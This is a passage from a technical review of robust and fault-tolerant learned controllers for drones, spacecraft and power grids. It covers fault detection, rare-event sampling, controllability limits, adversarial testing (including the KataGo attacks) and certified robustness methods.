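An observer can fail to identify combined faults because different faults may produce the same data. Wafi gives a mathematical test of whether faults can be distinguished, which implies that four measurements can identify at most four faults. In the study's linear model, the test also fails for any constant sensor bias. The drone responds to commands identically at every altitude, so an altimeter that reads a metre too high produces the same data as a drone that is a metre higher. One of the three simulated combinations includes two sensor faults, and the study doesn't explain how the observer could distinguish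 them from real movement.

When faults are rare, false alarms can outnumber real ones. Suppose a fault occurs in one flight in 1,000, and a detector catches every fault but raises an alarm in 1 percent of healthy flights. Out of 1,000 flights, about 11 produce an alarm, and only one of those has a fault. The false alarms hardly matter if the response is a small correction, but they are a serious problem if it is an emergency landing. Requiring the alarm to persist for longer reduces false alarms but delays the response to real faults.

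Switching to the wrong controller can be worse than a delay. *Fault-Geometry-Aware Control Allocation for Emergency Quadrotor Landing* (Suhas, Salwan and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of dividing force among a drone's motors when one motor was slightly less than half as effective as normal. None of the methods used a learned policy. When motor 2 was weak, the drone landed safely in all 30 simulated trials with one method and in 3 with another. When motor 4 was weak, it never landed safely with the first method but did so 23 times with the second. A supervisor that chose the method based on which motor was weak landed the drone safely in 117 of 120 trials, but it was given the motor's identity and the severity of the fault, which a real detector would have to estimate.

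### Inferring the fault from recent history

An encoder is a network that compresses recent measurements and commands into a few numbers, which the policy receives along with its usual measurements. If the same command produces less roll than before, the numbers change and the policy can respond. Designers don't have to list the possible faults or define what the numbers mean.

In *MAVEN*, the encoder learns by predicting the drone's next reading and reward. After less than an hour of training in simulation, the policy flew a real drone through a series of waypoints at high speed, even when one rotor had lost up to 70 percent of its maximum thrust. Zhou and colleagues let the policy choose a new path to suit the damaged drone, whereas in most earlier work on motor faults, the drone held a position or followed a fixed path.

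The controller in *Reinforcement Learning-based Fault-Tolerant Control for Quadrotor with Online Transformer Adaptation* learns in two phases. In the first, an encoder receives the drone's true physical parameters, and the policy trains with the encoder's output. In the second, both stay frozen while a transformer learns to reproduce the encoder's output from the last second of motion and commands. Only the policy and the transformer run in operation.

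Just after a fault begins, most of the readings in the history are from before it. At 30 commands per second, only six of the last 30 readings reflect a fault that began 0.2 seconds ago. Castan and Olivarez-Mendez tested a policy that received a summary of the last 32 readings. It lost 15.2 percentage points when faults appeared mid-run, compared with 5.5 for RAFT. They attribute the loss to the time the history takes to fill, but the network that produced the summary was untrained, and a policy with a better network might have lost less.

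Some faults barely show in the motion. A thruster stuck open pushes constantly regardless of the command, which can look like an outside force. Small test movements might reveal the fault but would somewhat reduce task performance. An encoder may also, without any warning, give a misleading summary of a fault unlike any in its training. Engineers may therefore want an estimate they can read, but training the summary to match the true fault lowered success on the floating platform by 11 points.

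### A correction added to a conventional controller

The last design keeps the existing controller and adds the policy's output to its command:

$$u_t = u_{\text{nom}}(s_t) + \Delta u_t, \qquad \Delta u_t = \pi(s_t)$$

Designers can cap the correction $\Delta u_t$, which limits the harm a bad policy can do. In the transformer study, the conventional part is a PID controller, which responds to the current error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The policy can add at most 20 percent of the PID command. These are the success rates over 100 simulated flights with one weakened motor:

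| Controller | Training drone | Heavier drone | Lighter drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| PID alone | 53% | 55% | 45% |
| PID plus correction, older type of history network | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| PID plus correction, transformer | 95% | 91% | 96% |

The test was lenient because a flight counted as a success if the drone stayed within 17 centimetres of its target for one second. Still, the learned correction clearly helped, including on two drones the policy had not trained on.

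The cap determines how much of a fault the correction can offset. Thrust is proportional to the square of motor speed, so a 30 percent loss of thrust means the motor runs at $\sqrt{0.7} = 0.84$ of the commanded speed. Restoring the thrust requires a command 19.5 percent higher, just within the cap. The study's worst fault, a 36 percent loss, requires a command 25 percent higher, so the PID part has to supply the rest. Raising the cap would cover worse faults but also let the policy make larger harmful errors.

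It's easy to overestimate how much the learned part of a controller contributes. Lu and colleagues' review of spacecraft applications describes a study that removed components one by one and found that the conventional controller produced most of the response. A team should at least test the conventional controller alone under the same faults.

The correction can also be added to a policy that is already trained. *Cerebellar-Inspired Residual Control for Fault Recovery* (2026) freezes the policy and adapts the correction during operation, using recordings of fault-free motion as a reference. This suits unforeseen faults, but it means the controller changes after testing.

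### What has flown

| Study | Fault | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Up to 70% of one rotor's maximum thrust | Real flights |
| Transformer study | Up to 36% of one motor's thrust | Simulation |
| Castan and Olivarez-Mendez | Up to four of eight thrusters | Simulation |
| Wafi | Up to four actuator and sensor faults | Simulation, with flights planned |
| Lu and colleagues, FaultNet | Weak or biased spacecraft actuators | Simulation |
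| Suhas and colleagues | About half of one motor's effectiveness | Simulation running the drone's firmware |

Another controller, cited by Castan and Olivarez-Mendez, brought underwater robots to the surface in 85.7 percent of real-world tests without identifying the fault. A learned controller has also run in orbit, on the InnoCube nanosatellite. According to Lu and colleagues' review, it met its pointing target in all seven trials, compared with three of seven for the onboard controller. These trials tested ordinary pointing, not recovery from a fault.

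### Giving rare faults enough practice

If an aircraft with four motors has a motor fault in one flight in 1,000, then 100,000 simulated flights contain about 100 faults, or 25 per motor, which is very little training data for a neural network. Engineers usually simulate the fault more often, for example in one flight in five, which gives about 5,000 faults per motor.

Oversampling changes the objective, because the average now treats the fault as 200 times as common as it is. Importance sampling corrects this by weighting each flight by its true probability divided by its sampled probability:

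$$w_{\text{fault}} = \frac{0.001}{0.2} = 0.005, \qquad w_{\text{healthy}} = \frac{0.999}{0.8} \approx 1.249$$

Suppose a fast policy returns 100 on a healthy flight and −500 with the fault, while a careful policy returns 99 and 50.

| Average return | Fast policy | Careful policy |
|---|---|---|
| True rate, 1 in 1,000 | 99.4 | 98.95 |
| Oversampled, without weights | −20 | 89.2 |
| Oversampled, with weights | 99.4 | 98.95 |

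The weights restore the true average, so training again favors the policy that crashes. A team that wants fault tolerance even if the average gets worse should leave the weights out or choose them deliberately. Once training is fully under way, the floating-platform study draws the number of faulty thrusters from zero to four with equal probability, so 80 percent of its runs contain a fault, and it doesn't reweight them.

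The rate at which faults are sampled in training matters most for decisions the policy makes before a fault or without knowing about it, such as how fast to fly. Once a policy can recognise the fault reliably, its best response is the same whether the fault is rare or common. The detector designs are therefore less sensitive to the sampling rate than a single policy that has to compromise.

*FIRE* (2022), a study of computing services that move between servers, applies the weights to every update of its estimated action values. It also adjusts the sampling rate separately for each state during training. *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (2021) uses the same principle to measure how often a finished policy fails. Ordinary sampling measures this poorly because 1,000 flights have a 37 percent chance of containing no fault.

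### Faults that no policy can absorb

More training can't help if the remaining actuators are too weak. For a standard four-rotor drone to hover level without turning, each rotor has to carry a quarter of the weight. If the healthy drone's full thrust is $R$ times its weight, a weakened rotor must keep at least $1/R$ of its maximum thrust. The three drones in the transformer study have $R = 2.25$, 2 and 2.8, so their minimums are 44, 50 and 36 percent. The worst simulated fault left 64 percent, so all three drones could physically have hovered.

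There can be a very sharp limit to how much motor weakness a controller can withstand. With motor 2 weakened, the better method in Suhas and colleagues' tests landed safely in none of 30 trials at a remaining motor effectiveness of 0.4952, and in all 30 at 0.4958. A 10 percent error in the drone's mass moved the limit by 0.050, and the same error in its thrust coefficient moved it by up to 0.055. The $1/R$ rule predicts the same two shifts, so lack of thrust probably set the limit. Suhas and colleagues do not claim that it is a formal limit of controllability.

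Extra rotors don't always keep a drone controllable after one fails. *Controllability Analysis and Degraded Control for a Class of Hexacopters* (2013) proves that one class of six-rotor drone becomes uncontrollable after losing a single rotor. In the common layout where neighbouring rotors spin in opposite directions, the drone can balance only if the rotor opposite the dead one is completely off. Correcting a tilt in one direction would then require that rotor to push downwards, which it can't do.

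*Controllability Analysis for Multirotor Helicopter Rotor Degradation and Failure* (2014) turns this reasoning into a test that a team can run before training. Let $\Omega$ be the set of all total forces and torques that the remaining rotors can produce, and $G$ the combination needed to hover. The margin is the distance from $G$ to the edge of $\Omega$:

$$\rho = \min_{y \in \partial\Omega} \|y - G\|$$

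The margin counts as negative if $G$ lies outside the set. A positive margin means the drone can still push and turn a little in every direction. In practice, the test could go as follows:

1. Calculate the margin for every fault in the specification, including combinations.
2. Repeat the calculation with the mass, battery level and thrust at the unfavourable ends of their ranges.
3. If the margin is zero or negative, take the fault out of training and list it as a deliberate omission. Then change the equipment or the task.
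4. If the margin is small but positive, search in simulation for commands that save the machine, because a drone near the ground may have enough force but too little time.

The same check works for a grid. If a generator should add 50 megawatts but a faulty valve limits the increase to 30, the team calculates whether the other generators can supply the missing 20 without overloading a line.

A failed test applies only to the task as specified, and a less demanding version may still be possible. Suhas and colleagues cite studies in which drones recovered from the complete loss of a rotor by giving up control of their heading and spinning. A satellite with a failed reaction wheel can no longer turn freely in every direction, but it may still reach its target orientation by a longer route. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies for Underactuated Satellite Attitude Control* (2025) trains policies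 for that case and tests them in simulation and on a real-time system built with ground versions of a spacecraft's components.

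## Testing the trained controller with new attacks

A controller can learn to beat the adversary it trained with and still lose to a different one. Testers therefore freeze the trained controller, then test it under increasingly difficult conditions, from ordinary operation to attackers built to defeat it.

### Six tests in order

| Test | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nominal runs | Whether the controller does its normal job | Its response to any attack or fault |
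| 2. Random disturbances within the specification | Tolerance of ordinary noise and faults | Rare, harmful combinations |
| 3. The adversary from training | Whether training worked against that adversary | Whether the controller has learned only that adversary's habits |
| 4. A fresh adversary, trained against the frozen controller | That a weakness exists, and how much damage it allows | Whether a better search would find more |
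| 5. Attacks built against other controllers | What an outsider with no access could do | What an attacker with access could do |
| 6. Disturbances outside the specification | How quickly performance falls beyond the limits | Conditions that nobody thought to try |

Good results in the early tests are only weak evidence that a controller will do well in the fourth. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) compares programs that play a card game. Agents that were closely matched when they played each other differed by 28 percentage points when each played a learner trained to beat it. The study trained only one such learner per agent, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

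*Probing and Enhancing the Robustness of GNN-based QEC Decoders with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) illustrates why the adversary has to be new. A learned attacker found one especially weak input to a neural network that identifies errors in a quantum computer. Adversarial training cut the successful attacks on that input by 96 percent, from 36,610 to 1,339. The researchers then trained another attacker from scratch against the hardened network, and most of its successes came from a different weak input.

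The fifth test also checks the fourth. If an attack borrowed from another controller does more harm than the fresh adversary, the fresh adversary was not trained well enough, because it could have used the same attack. In *When Actions Disappear* (2026), an adversary removes some of a game-playing agent's actions, and attacks learned against one agent also worked on others. Learned removal did 2.2 times as much damage as random removal in a game with 50 states, and 4.8 times as much in one with 5,531. Researchers have also tested this kind of transfer with adversaries that cut power lines.

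A team can sometimes test every attack that a small specification allows. The competition adversary described earlier can disconnect one of ten lines at any of 288 times in a day, which makes 2,880 possible attacks per day, and a simulator can run them all. A 28-day episode has about $10^{97}$ possible attack sequences, so the team has to search among them instead of running them all.

For the last test, the team might double the permitted sensor error, disconnect two lines or extend an outage from four hours to twelve. It should report these results separately, since the conditions exceed what the controller was required to withstand. The results still matter because the specified limits are estimates. A controller that survives 95 percent of runs at the limit but only 10 percent just beyond it is a poor choice if the limit could be slightly wrong.

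### One grid controller, three attackers

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, tested a ready-made Grid2Op controller on a simulated grid with 14 substations. The attackers in their tests changed the controller's observations but not the grid itself, and had no access to the controller's parameters.

The **random attacker** imitates faulty measurements. At each step, with a set probability, it picks one reading. It replaces that reading with zero 20 percent of the time and otherwise multiplies it by a random factor. The error lasts six steps (half an hour) on average.

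The **gradient attacker** acts at every step. It raises and lowers each reading by 0.01 to measure how the controller's preference for its best action changes, then shifts all the readings in the direction that weakens that preference. It keeps each reading within 10 percent of the true value, the band discussed earlier.

The **learned attacker** uses reinforcement learning to choose when and how to attack. It can do nothing, use errors of up to 10 percent to push the controller towards a particular action, or replace up to three readings with zero or a very large number.

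Three main measures compare each attacked run with an undisturbed one: total reward, the number of steps before the grid fails, and reward per action. The last one falls when false data causes needless switching. The results are averages over 35 episodes of up to 8,064 steps. Under the random and gradient attackers, reward and survival time mostly stayed above 90 percent of their undisturbed values. The exception was the random attacker at its highest setting, which added a new error at every step. Under the learned attacker, all three measures fell below 30 percent of their undisturbed values.

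Tjhay and colleagues measure stability by counting the steps at which the attack changes the controller's action:

$$\sum_k \mathbb{1}\big[a_k^{\text{adv}} \ne a_k\big]$$

Here $a_k$ is the action at step $k$ without the attack and $a_k^{\text{adv}}$ is the action with it. A similarity score compares the two actions. Half of the score depends on how many individual switching changes they share, with partial credit for near matches, and half on whether they affect the same substations. Suppose two actions each change two connections at one substation. If one change is identical and the other moves the same connection to the opposite busbar, the score is $(0.75 + 1)/2 = 0.875$. Identical actions score 1. The score is undefined when either action is to do nothing, because the formula would divide by zero, and this is a gap for a controller that often has nothing to do.

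The study measures survival as the number of steps the grid spends in a permitted state. For recovery, it measures the time from the start of a disturbance to the lowest reward, the time from that low to the highest reward that follows, and the area between the attacked and undisturbed reward curves. It also tracks how closely the grid's state matches what it would have been without the attack.

| Measure | Random, 20% of steps | Random, every step | Gradient | Learned |
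|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions changed per 1,000 steps | 6.1 | 33.7 | 1.7 | 53.4 |
| Similarity of the changed actions | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.240 | 0.025 |
| Drops in reward per 1,000 steps | 0.64 | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Steps for reward to recover | 527 | 405 | 467 | 518 |
| Steps for grid state to recover | 331 | 304 | 452 | 1,057 |

The gradient attacker changed very few actions, and the replacements were often similar to the originals. Reward per action rose above 120 percent of normal, which suggests that the controller switched less often.

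The recovery figures can mislead unless they are read alongside the survival time. The learned attacker caused the fewest drops in reward per 1,000 steps, although it was by far the most destructive. This is probably because a drop that ends in a blackout leaves no recovery to measure, so the averages mostly describe disturbances that the grid survived.

The comparison between attackers is also uneven, because the gradient attacker had to stay within 10 percent while the learned one could report zero on a loaded line. That freedom must explain some of the learned attacker's advantage. But the random attacker could report zeros too, and it did far less damage at its highest setting, where about six readings would have been wrong at any moment and roughly one of them would have been zero. So choosing the right readings at the right time probably mattered a good deal. Testing a learned attacker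 confined to the 10 percent band would show how much.

The study tested one controller, which had no training against false data, on a very small grid. The results are good evidence that random noise and a simple gradient attack can miss a serious weakness, but much weaker evidence about how larger or hardened controllers would perform. Tjhay and colleagues leave the choice of pass marks to future work.

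### How hard to search

A new adversary is also a learning program, so someone has to choose settings such as its learning rate. Andam and colleagues trained 432 versions of the PA-AD attacker, each with different settings, against each of six defended controllers. They compared the strongest 5 percent, about 22 versions, for each controller and found little overlap. An attacker tuned against one defence can therefore make another look robust when it isn't.

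Few teams can run the full search, which took about 1,380 processor-hours per controller, including 935 for PA-AD. A random sample of attack settings may be a reasonable start. In a test with another attack on one type of controller, trying 56 randomly chosen settings produced an attack nearly as strong as the strongest in the full grid of 432.

Restarting the same attack from different random starting points also helps. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) ran a gradient attack from five starting points and kept the worst result. The three controllers ranked in the same order as before, which is some evidence that the ranking was not due to a weak search.

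The team also has to decide how to combine the scores from many attackers. Andam and colleagues found that a controller that collapsed completely under some attacks still ranked first by both mean and median. The minimum revealed the failure, as did CVaR, which here is the average over the most damaging fraction $\alpha$ of attackers. On the Walker2d robot, Advis had a better CVaR than the smoothness penalty for $\alpha$ up to 0.02 and a worse one above that. A team should fix $\alpha$ before it sees the results so that it can't pick the value that favours its own method.

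### Whether robustness carries over

Most studies test a controller against the kind of disturbance it trained for. *Robust Gymnasium* offers more than 60 simulated tasks in which researchers can disturb the observations, rewards, actions or environment. Its experiments apply the disturbance either during both training and testing or only during testing.

Every type of disturbance exposed weaknesses in at least some methods. On HalfCheetah, random noise in the observations or actions quickly reduced the return of ordinary PPO, and reduced it more when the noise appeared only in testing. OMPO, a method designed for changing dynamics, did much worse when gravity and wind varied or when the robot's torso and feet changed length. On two robot-arm tasks, researchers varied features of the scene together, such as a door's distance and the height of its handle. ATLA, designed for false measurements,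 was less robust on these tasks than RSC, which was designed for features that change together.

Some results were less expected. Of two methods that learn under safety limits, one deteriorated quickly under noise, while the other did better with noise than without it. In another test, a large language model received the task description, the current state and the reward, and wrote a false state for the controller to see. These false states did more harm than uniform noise from the same range. No controller in the main experiments was trained against one type of disturbance and tested against another, so the experiments give only indirect evidence about transfer.

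The 2026 robot tests allow a more direct check for false measurements. ATLA trains its controllers against the SA-RL attack, and PA-ATLA trains them against PA-AD. Andam and colleagues tested both with newly trained attackers of three types:

| Controller and robot | Return under RS | Under SA-RL | Under PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLA, HalfCheetah | 974 | **343** | 447 |
| ATLA, Hopper | **869** | 1,452 | 896 |
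| ATLA, Walker2d | **222** | 379 | 418 |
| PA-ATLA, HalfCheetah | 2,577 | **1,934** | 2,115 |
| PA-ATLA, Hopper | **615** | 772 | 856 |
| PA-ATLA, Walker2d | **1,624** | 4,701 | 3,737 |

In five of the six rows, the lowest return (in bold) came from a type of attack that the controller had not trained against. Some of the differences between attacks are small compared with the spread between episodes. The difference in the last row is harder to attribute to that spread, because a team that tested only with SA-RL would have reported a return almost three times the lowest one.

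Training on one attack can still help against others, depending on the method. *ASGARD* (2026) used two methods to train drone controllers against tampering with the pitch command, then tested them against attacks on roll, thrust and gain. Drones trained with the ASGARD method finished 77 percent of their missions and crashed in 7 percent, while those trained with the other method, ARMOR, finished 49 percent and crashed in 35 percent. The test covers only attacks that alter the controller's commands, so it doesn't show that either controller could handle a false altimeter reading.

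*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) reports a similar split for simulated driving. Agents trained with standard adversarial methods often did well against the attacks they trained on but worse against unfamiliar ones. Agents trained with the study's own method, ADV-0, held up across attackers when results were averaged over six learning algorithms. In both studies, the researchers had designed the method that transferred best, so independent tests would be valuable.

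### Defences beaten by new attackers in Go

Go has the longest public record of attackers and defenders adapting to each other. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an adversary trained to beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program. The adversary gets KataGo to form a ring-shaped group of stones, and KataGo wrongly treats the stones as safe until it is too late to save them. The adversary generally plays badly and loses to amateurs. Its attack still worked when KataGo searched up to ten million positions before each move, and one of the researchers learned to carry it out by hand.

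KataGo's developer began adding ring-shaped positions to its training games in December 2022. The program soon stopped losing to the original adversary. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new adversaries against this defence and two others. The second defence used nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns training, and the third replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a vision transformer.

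| Defence | New attacker's win rate | Positions searched per move | Attacker's computing, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added positions, December 2023 | 91% | 512 | 6% |
| Added positions, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 | Not stated |
| Nine rounds of training | 81% | 512 | Under 5% |
| Nine rounds, longer-trained attacker | 42% | 65,536 | 26% |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 | Not stated |

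The defences made attacks harder. The attacker that beat the nine-round defender in 81 percent of games won only 4 percent when that defender searched 4,096 positions per move. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful new attack on every defence. Most of the new attacks were variants of the original ring, but the attacker with the 91 percent win rate instead used a trick based on a rule against repeating positions.

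In a comment on *Beyond the board exploring AI robustness through Go*, KataGo's developer explains why the fix generalized so poorly. Ring-shaped groups are rare in games that KataGo plays against itself, and they vary enormously in size, in what lies inside the ring and in the placement of surrounding groups. An adversary finds one or two variants that work and exploits them, and the defender then learns those but remains weak against the others.

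Go is in some ways an easier case than a power grid, because its rules are exact and each side has a limited set of legal moves. In other ways it is harder, because a Go adversary acts throughout the game, while a grid specification may allow one outage a day. The Go results therefore can't be used to predict how often a new attacker would beat a hardened grid controller, but they are a strong reason to train such an attacker before trusting the controller. They also suggest how to divide the effort, since finding attacks in the nine-round contest took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

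### How many clean runs are enough?

Suppose a controller fails in a fraction $p$ of runs. The chance that $n$ independent runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate after $n$ runs without a failure:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a controller gets through 208 simulated weeks, or four years, without a blackout, its failure rate could still be as high as 1.4 percent per week, or about one blackout every 16 months. With only 35 clean runs, the rate could be as high as 8.2 percent. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. A single failure in $n$ runs raises the upper limit on the failure rate from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$.

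The formula assumes that the runs are independent and resemble service conditions. Weeks taken from the same simulated winter are not independent, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs. When an adversary is present, the limit applies only to that adversary, so 30,000 runs without a failure against a weak adversary provide almost no evidence about how the controller would perform against a strong one.

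**Paired seeds.** A seed is the number that starts a simulator's random draws. Two controllers run on the same seeds face the same demand and weather, so a real difference between them is easier to detect. For example, Krame Kadurha and colleagues' controller completed 706 of 764 weeks when it prepared for announced outages and 689 when it did not. If these results had come from two separate sets of weeks, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 12 percent of the time. But both results came from the same weeks, of which 23 succeeded only with preparation and 6 only without it. A split at least that uneven would arise by chance about 0.2 percent of the time.

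Pairing works less well if the adversary responds to the grid's state. Once two controllers have acted differently, an adversary that favours heavily loaded lines may attack different lines in each controller's test.

The same training method can produce a good controller from one random seed and a fragile one from another. The path-finding study trained its best method from three seeds. Average success under attack was almost identical, at 94.6, 95.1 and 94.6 percent, but success in the worst test setting was 72.5, 75.8 and 84.2 percent. Researchers comparing methods should therefore report both average success and success in the worst setting. A team that will install a particular controller has to test that controller, and if the team chose it for its high score under attack, the final test needs new attackers.

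**Rare-event simulation.** Besides importance sampling, described earlier, a team can estimate very low failure rates with splitting, which divides the path to a blackout into stages. Suppose a line overloads in 5 percent of weeks, 4 percent of those overloads lead to the loss of a second line, and 5 percent of those losses end in a blackout. The blackout rate is $0.05 \times 0.04 \times 0.05 = 0.0001$ per week. The team estimates each stage's probability separately, starting new runs from saved states in which the previous stage has just happened.

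With 1,000 runs per stage, the estimate has a standard error of at least about 25 percent. The error could be larger because runs from the same saved state tend to resemble one another. Ordinary simulation would need about 160,000 weeks for the same precision. Splitting works only if the stages match how blackouts develop. Line loading was falling before the 2025 blackout in Spain, so a test based on overloads would probably have missed it.

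## Proving limits and adding checks during operation

Even 30,000 clean test runs can miss a failure. A certificate is a mathematical proof that covers every case in a defined set, including those no test tried. It holds only within that set, so a proof for sensor errors of up to 0.05 doesn't cover an error of 0.06 or a lost line. The easiest proofs cover a single decision. Operators would prefer a proof that covers a whole month, but that is much harder to get.

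### Proving that one decision cannot change

Bound propagation starts with the range of possible readings and calculates, layer by layer, the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a tiny invented network reads one line's loading $x$ and computes

$$h_1 = \max(0,\, x-0.90), \qquad h_2 = \max(0,\, x-0.95), \qquad m = h_1 - h_2$$

The controller relieves the line if $m$ is positive and otherwise waits. The sensor reads 0.97 and can be wrong by 0.05, so the true loading is between 0.92 and 1.02. Over that range, $h_1$ is between 0.02 and 0.12 and $h_2$ is between 0 and 0.07. Subtracting the ranges puts $m$ between −0.05 and 0.12. The lower limit is negative, so this calculation does not prove that the controller will relieve the line.

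$m$ can't actually be negative here. The calculation treated $h_1$ and $h_2$ as independent, although both depend on the same reading. Better methods write the bounds as linear functions of $x$ and split the range where the result is inconclusive. When $x$ is below 0.95, $h_2$ is zero and $m$ is at least 0.02, and when $x$ is above 0.95, $m = (x-0.90)-(x-0.95) = 0.05$. The controller therefore makes the same decision it would make with a perfect sensor.

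In a large network, the number of pieces can grow exponentially. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, note that the exact problem is NP-hard. In their comparison on small control tasks, tools based on linear bounds handled many checks faster than exact solvers. They also compare methods that map every input leading to an unsafe action. For an aircraft collision-avoidance network, the exact method took 6,352 seconds. An approximate method found 91 percent of the unsafe region in 12.8 seconds. A method that relies partly on sampling found about as much in 0.3 seconds, but its guarantee is only probabilistic.

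If every decision in an episode has a certificate, false readings within the limit can't change the return. But an episode on the grid has more than 8,000 decisions, and this guarantee no longer holds if even one of them is uncertified. The general loss bound for false observations is too loose to be useful in that case.

### Verified networks in power systems

The earliest work on grids checked neural networks that classify an operating point as safe or unsafe. In *Verification of Neural Network Behaviour*, Venzke and Chatzivasileiadis (2019) turned each network into an optimisation problem with one yes-or-no variable per neuron. For a grid with nine buses (connection points) and a network of 150 neurons, a typical check took 5.5 seconds. Removing 80 percent of the network's connections cut this to 0.3 seconds and lowered accuracy by half a percentage point. For a 162-bus grid and 400 neurons,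 the solver had no answer after 50 minutes with the full network, but took 22 to 30 seconds with the reduced one.

A certified answer can still be wrong. One analysis started from the point where all generation and load are at their minimum and calculated how far every input could rise before the reduced nine-bus network stopped classifying the grid as safe. The proof showed that this classification held up to 32.7 percent of each input's range, but the grid itself was safe only up to about 31.7 percent. The network was therefore certified to classify some unsafe operating points between those limits as safe.

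Later work included the grid's physics in the proof. *GPU-Accelerated Verification of Machine Learning Models for Power Systems* (2023) rewrites grid problems, including the network's physical constraints, in the form that modern verification tools accept. In *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow*, Giraud, Nellikkath and colleagues (2025) checked networks that predict the cheapest dispatch on grids of up to 793 buses. During training, they also penalized the worst violation that a quick bound calculation could not rule out. Each search for a proven limit was capped at 100 or 300 seconds.

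The table gives the largest violation of a generator's power limit, for networks that predict every voltage on the grid. The figures are per-unit, where one unit is usually 100 megawatts.

| Buses | Worst of 5,000 tests, trained with the penalty | Proven limit, ordinary training | Proven limit, trained with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 0.30 | 68.89 | 0.73 |
| 118 | 1.48 | 70.98 | 2.32 |
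| 300 | 3.70 | 171.85 | 17.20 |
| 793 | 0.76 | 3,820 | 4.66 |

The proven limit of 3,820 units is about 382,000 megawatts, on a grid whose total nominal load is 13,218 megawatts, so it mostly reflects how loose the calculation was. With the penalty, the worst violation on the same grid is between 76 megawatts, which a test found, and the proven limit of 466 megawatts. The penalty raised training time on this grid from 19.9 to 28.3 hours.

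When Giraud and colleagues say they verified all operational constraints, they mean that they calculated a limit on each violation. Few of these limits were zero, though the limit for line flows on the 57-bus grid was. The proofs cover only demand between 60 and 100 percent of nominal. The networks predict a single dispatch rather than control a grid over time, so the results are evidence about scale more than about reinforcement-learning controllers.

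*Fast and Certified Bounding of Security-Constrained DCOPF via Interval Bound Propagation* (2025) applies similar bounds directly to a grid planning problem, partly to identify cases with no feasible dispatch. That could help a team find attacks that no controller could withstand.

### A guaranteed success rate under added noise

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a whole episode without looking inside the network. The controller adds fresh random noise to every observation before the policy reads it, which makes a small false change hard to distinguish from the noise. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, proved that if the noisy controller succeeds with probability at least $p$ when nobody attacks, then under attack

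$$\Pr(\text{success}) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - B/\sigma\big)$$

$\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. $B$ is the attack's total size, calculated as the square root of the sum of squared errors over every reading and step of the episode.

If $p = 0.95$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, then $\Phi^{-1}(p) = 1.645$. The guaranteed success rate is $\Phi(1.645 - 0.5) = 0.87$ under an attack of total size 0.1 and $\Phi(1.645 - 2) = 0.36$ under one of total size 0.4.

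The attacker may adapt to everything that has happened so far, but must choose each change without knowing the noise that the controller is about to add. The noise must be independent and normally distributed, and the controller must keep adding it during operation. $p$ must also be a lower confidence limit. Kumar and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes per task for 95 percent confidence, which took a little over an hour for a short version of Pong and nearly four hours for the game Freeway. A team that saw 95 successes in only 100 episodes would have to use $p \approx 0.90$, and the guarantee against the smaller attack would drop from 0.87 to 0.78.

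The total size $B$ grows quickly on a grid. In the earlier specification template, an attacker could change six loading sensors by 0.10 each. For a single five-minute step, $B = 0.10\sqrt{6} \approx 0.245$, and the guarantee is 0.66. A two-hour attack covers 24 steps, so $B = 0.10\sqrt{144} = 1.2$ and the guarantee is practically zero. Restoring it to 0.87 would take noise with a standard deviation of 2.4, more than twice a line's thermal limit. Even noise of 0.2 would make it hard to tell 80 percent loading from 100 percent. *Reward Certification for Policy Smoothed Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also found that too much noise lowers the reward.

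Kumar and colleagues' guarantee also weakened as episodes got longer. In a version of Pong that ends after one goal, usually in about 100 steps, the guaranteed score was higher than an undefended controller's actual score under attack. For the full game, the guarantee was useless. The bound has to cover systems in which one early mistake ruins everything afterwards, and the paper constructs such a system that meets the bound exactly. A better guarantee therefore needs extra assumptions about the system.

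*CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) limits the error at each step to $\varepsilon$ instead of limiting the total. Over $H$ steps, the total can reach $\varepsilon\sqrt{H}$, which replaces $B$ in a similar formula. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, $\sigma = 0.2$ and 100 steps, the median return under attack is at least the 31st percentile of the return without an attack. Over a month of 8,064 steps, the guaranteed minimum for the median falls to roughly the worst return in 280,000 runs without an attack.

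CROP also certifies single decisions by averaging the estimated value of each action over the noise. With $\sigma = 0.2$, if the best action scores 0.8 and the next best 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, no error smaller than about 0.059 can change the choice. A third method uses these limits to search through every sequence of actions that an attack could cause, and reports the lowest return. Its bounds were often tight, but it only works in environments without randomness, so it can't account for random outages. Wu and colleagues found that controllers with the same score under attack could have very different certificates.

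### Following the controller and the system together

Smoothing gives a probability of success, whereas reachability analysis can show that a particular unsafe state never occurs. The analysis starts with a set of possible states, bounds all the actions the controller could take from them and all the states that could follow, and then repeats from those new states.

The unstable system from the section on physical disturbances shows why limits are difficult to prove. Its state follows $x_{t+1} = 2.7x_t - 0.45u_t - 0.15w_t$, and the controller chooses $u = 4.6x$. If $x$ is between −1 and 1, then $u$ is between −4.6 and 4.6. A calculation that treats $x$ and $u$ as independent gives a range of ±4.77 for the next state and about ±2,470 for the state after five steps, even with no disturbance. But $u$ depends on $x$, so without a disturbance each step actually multiplies the state by 0.63.

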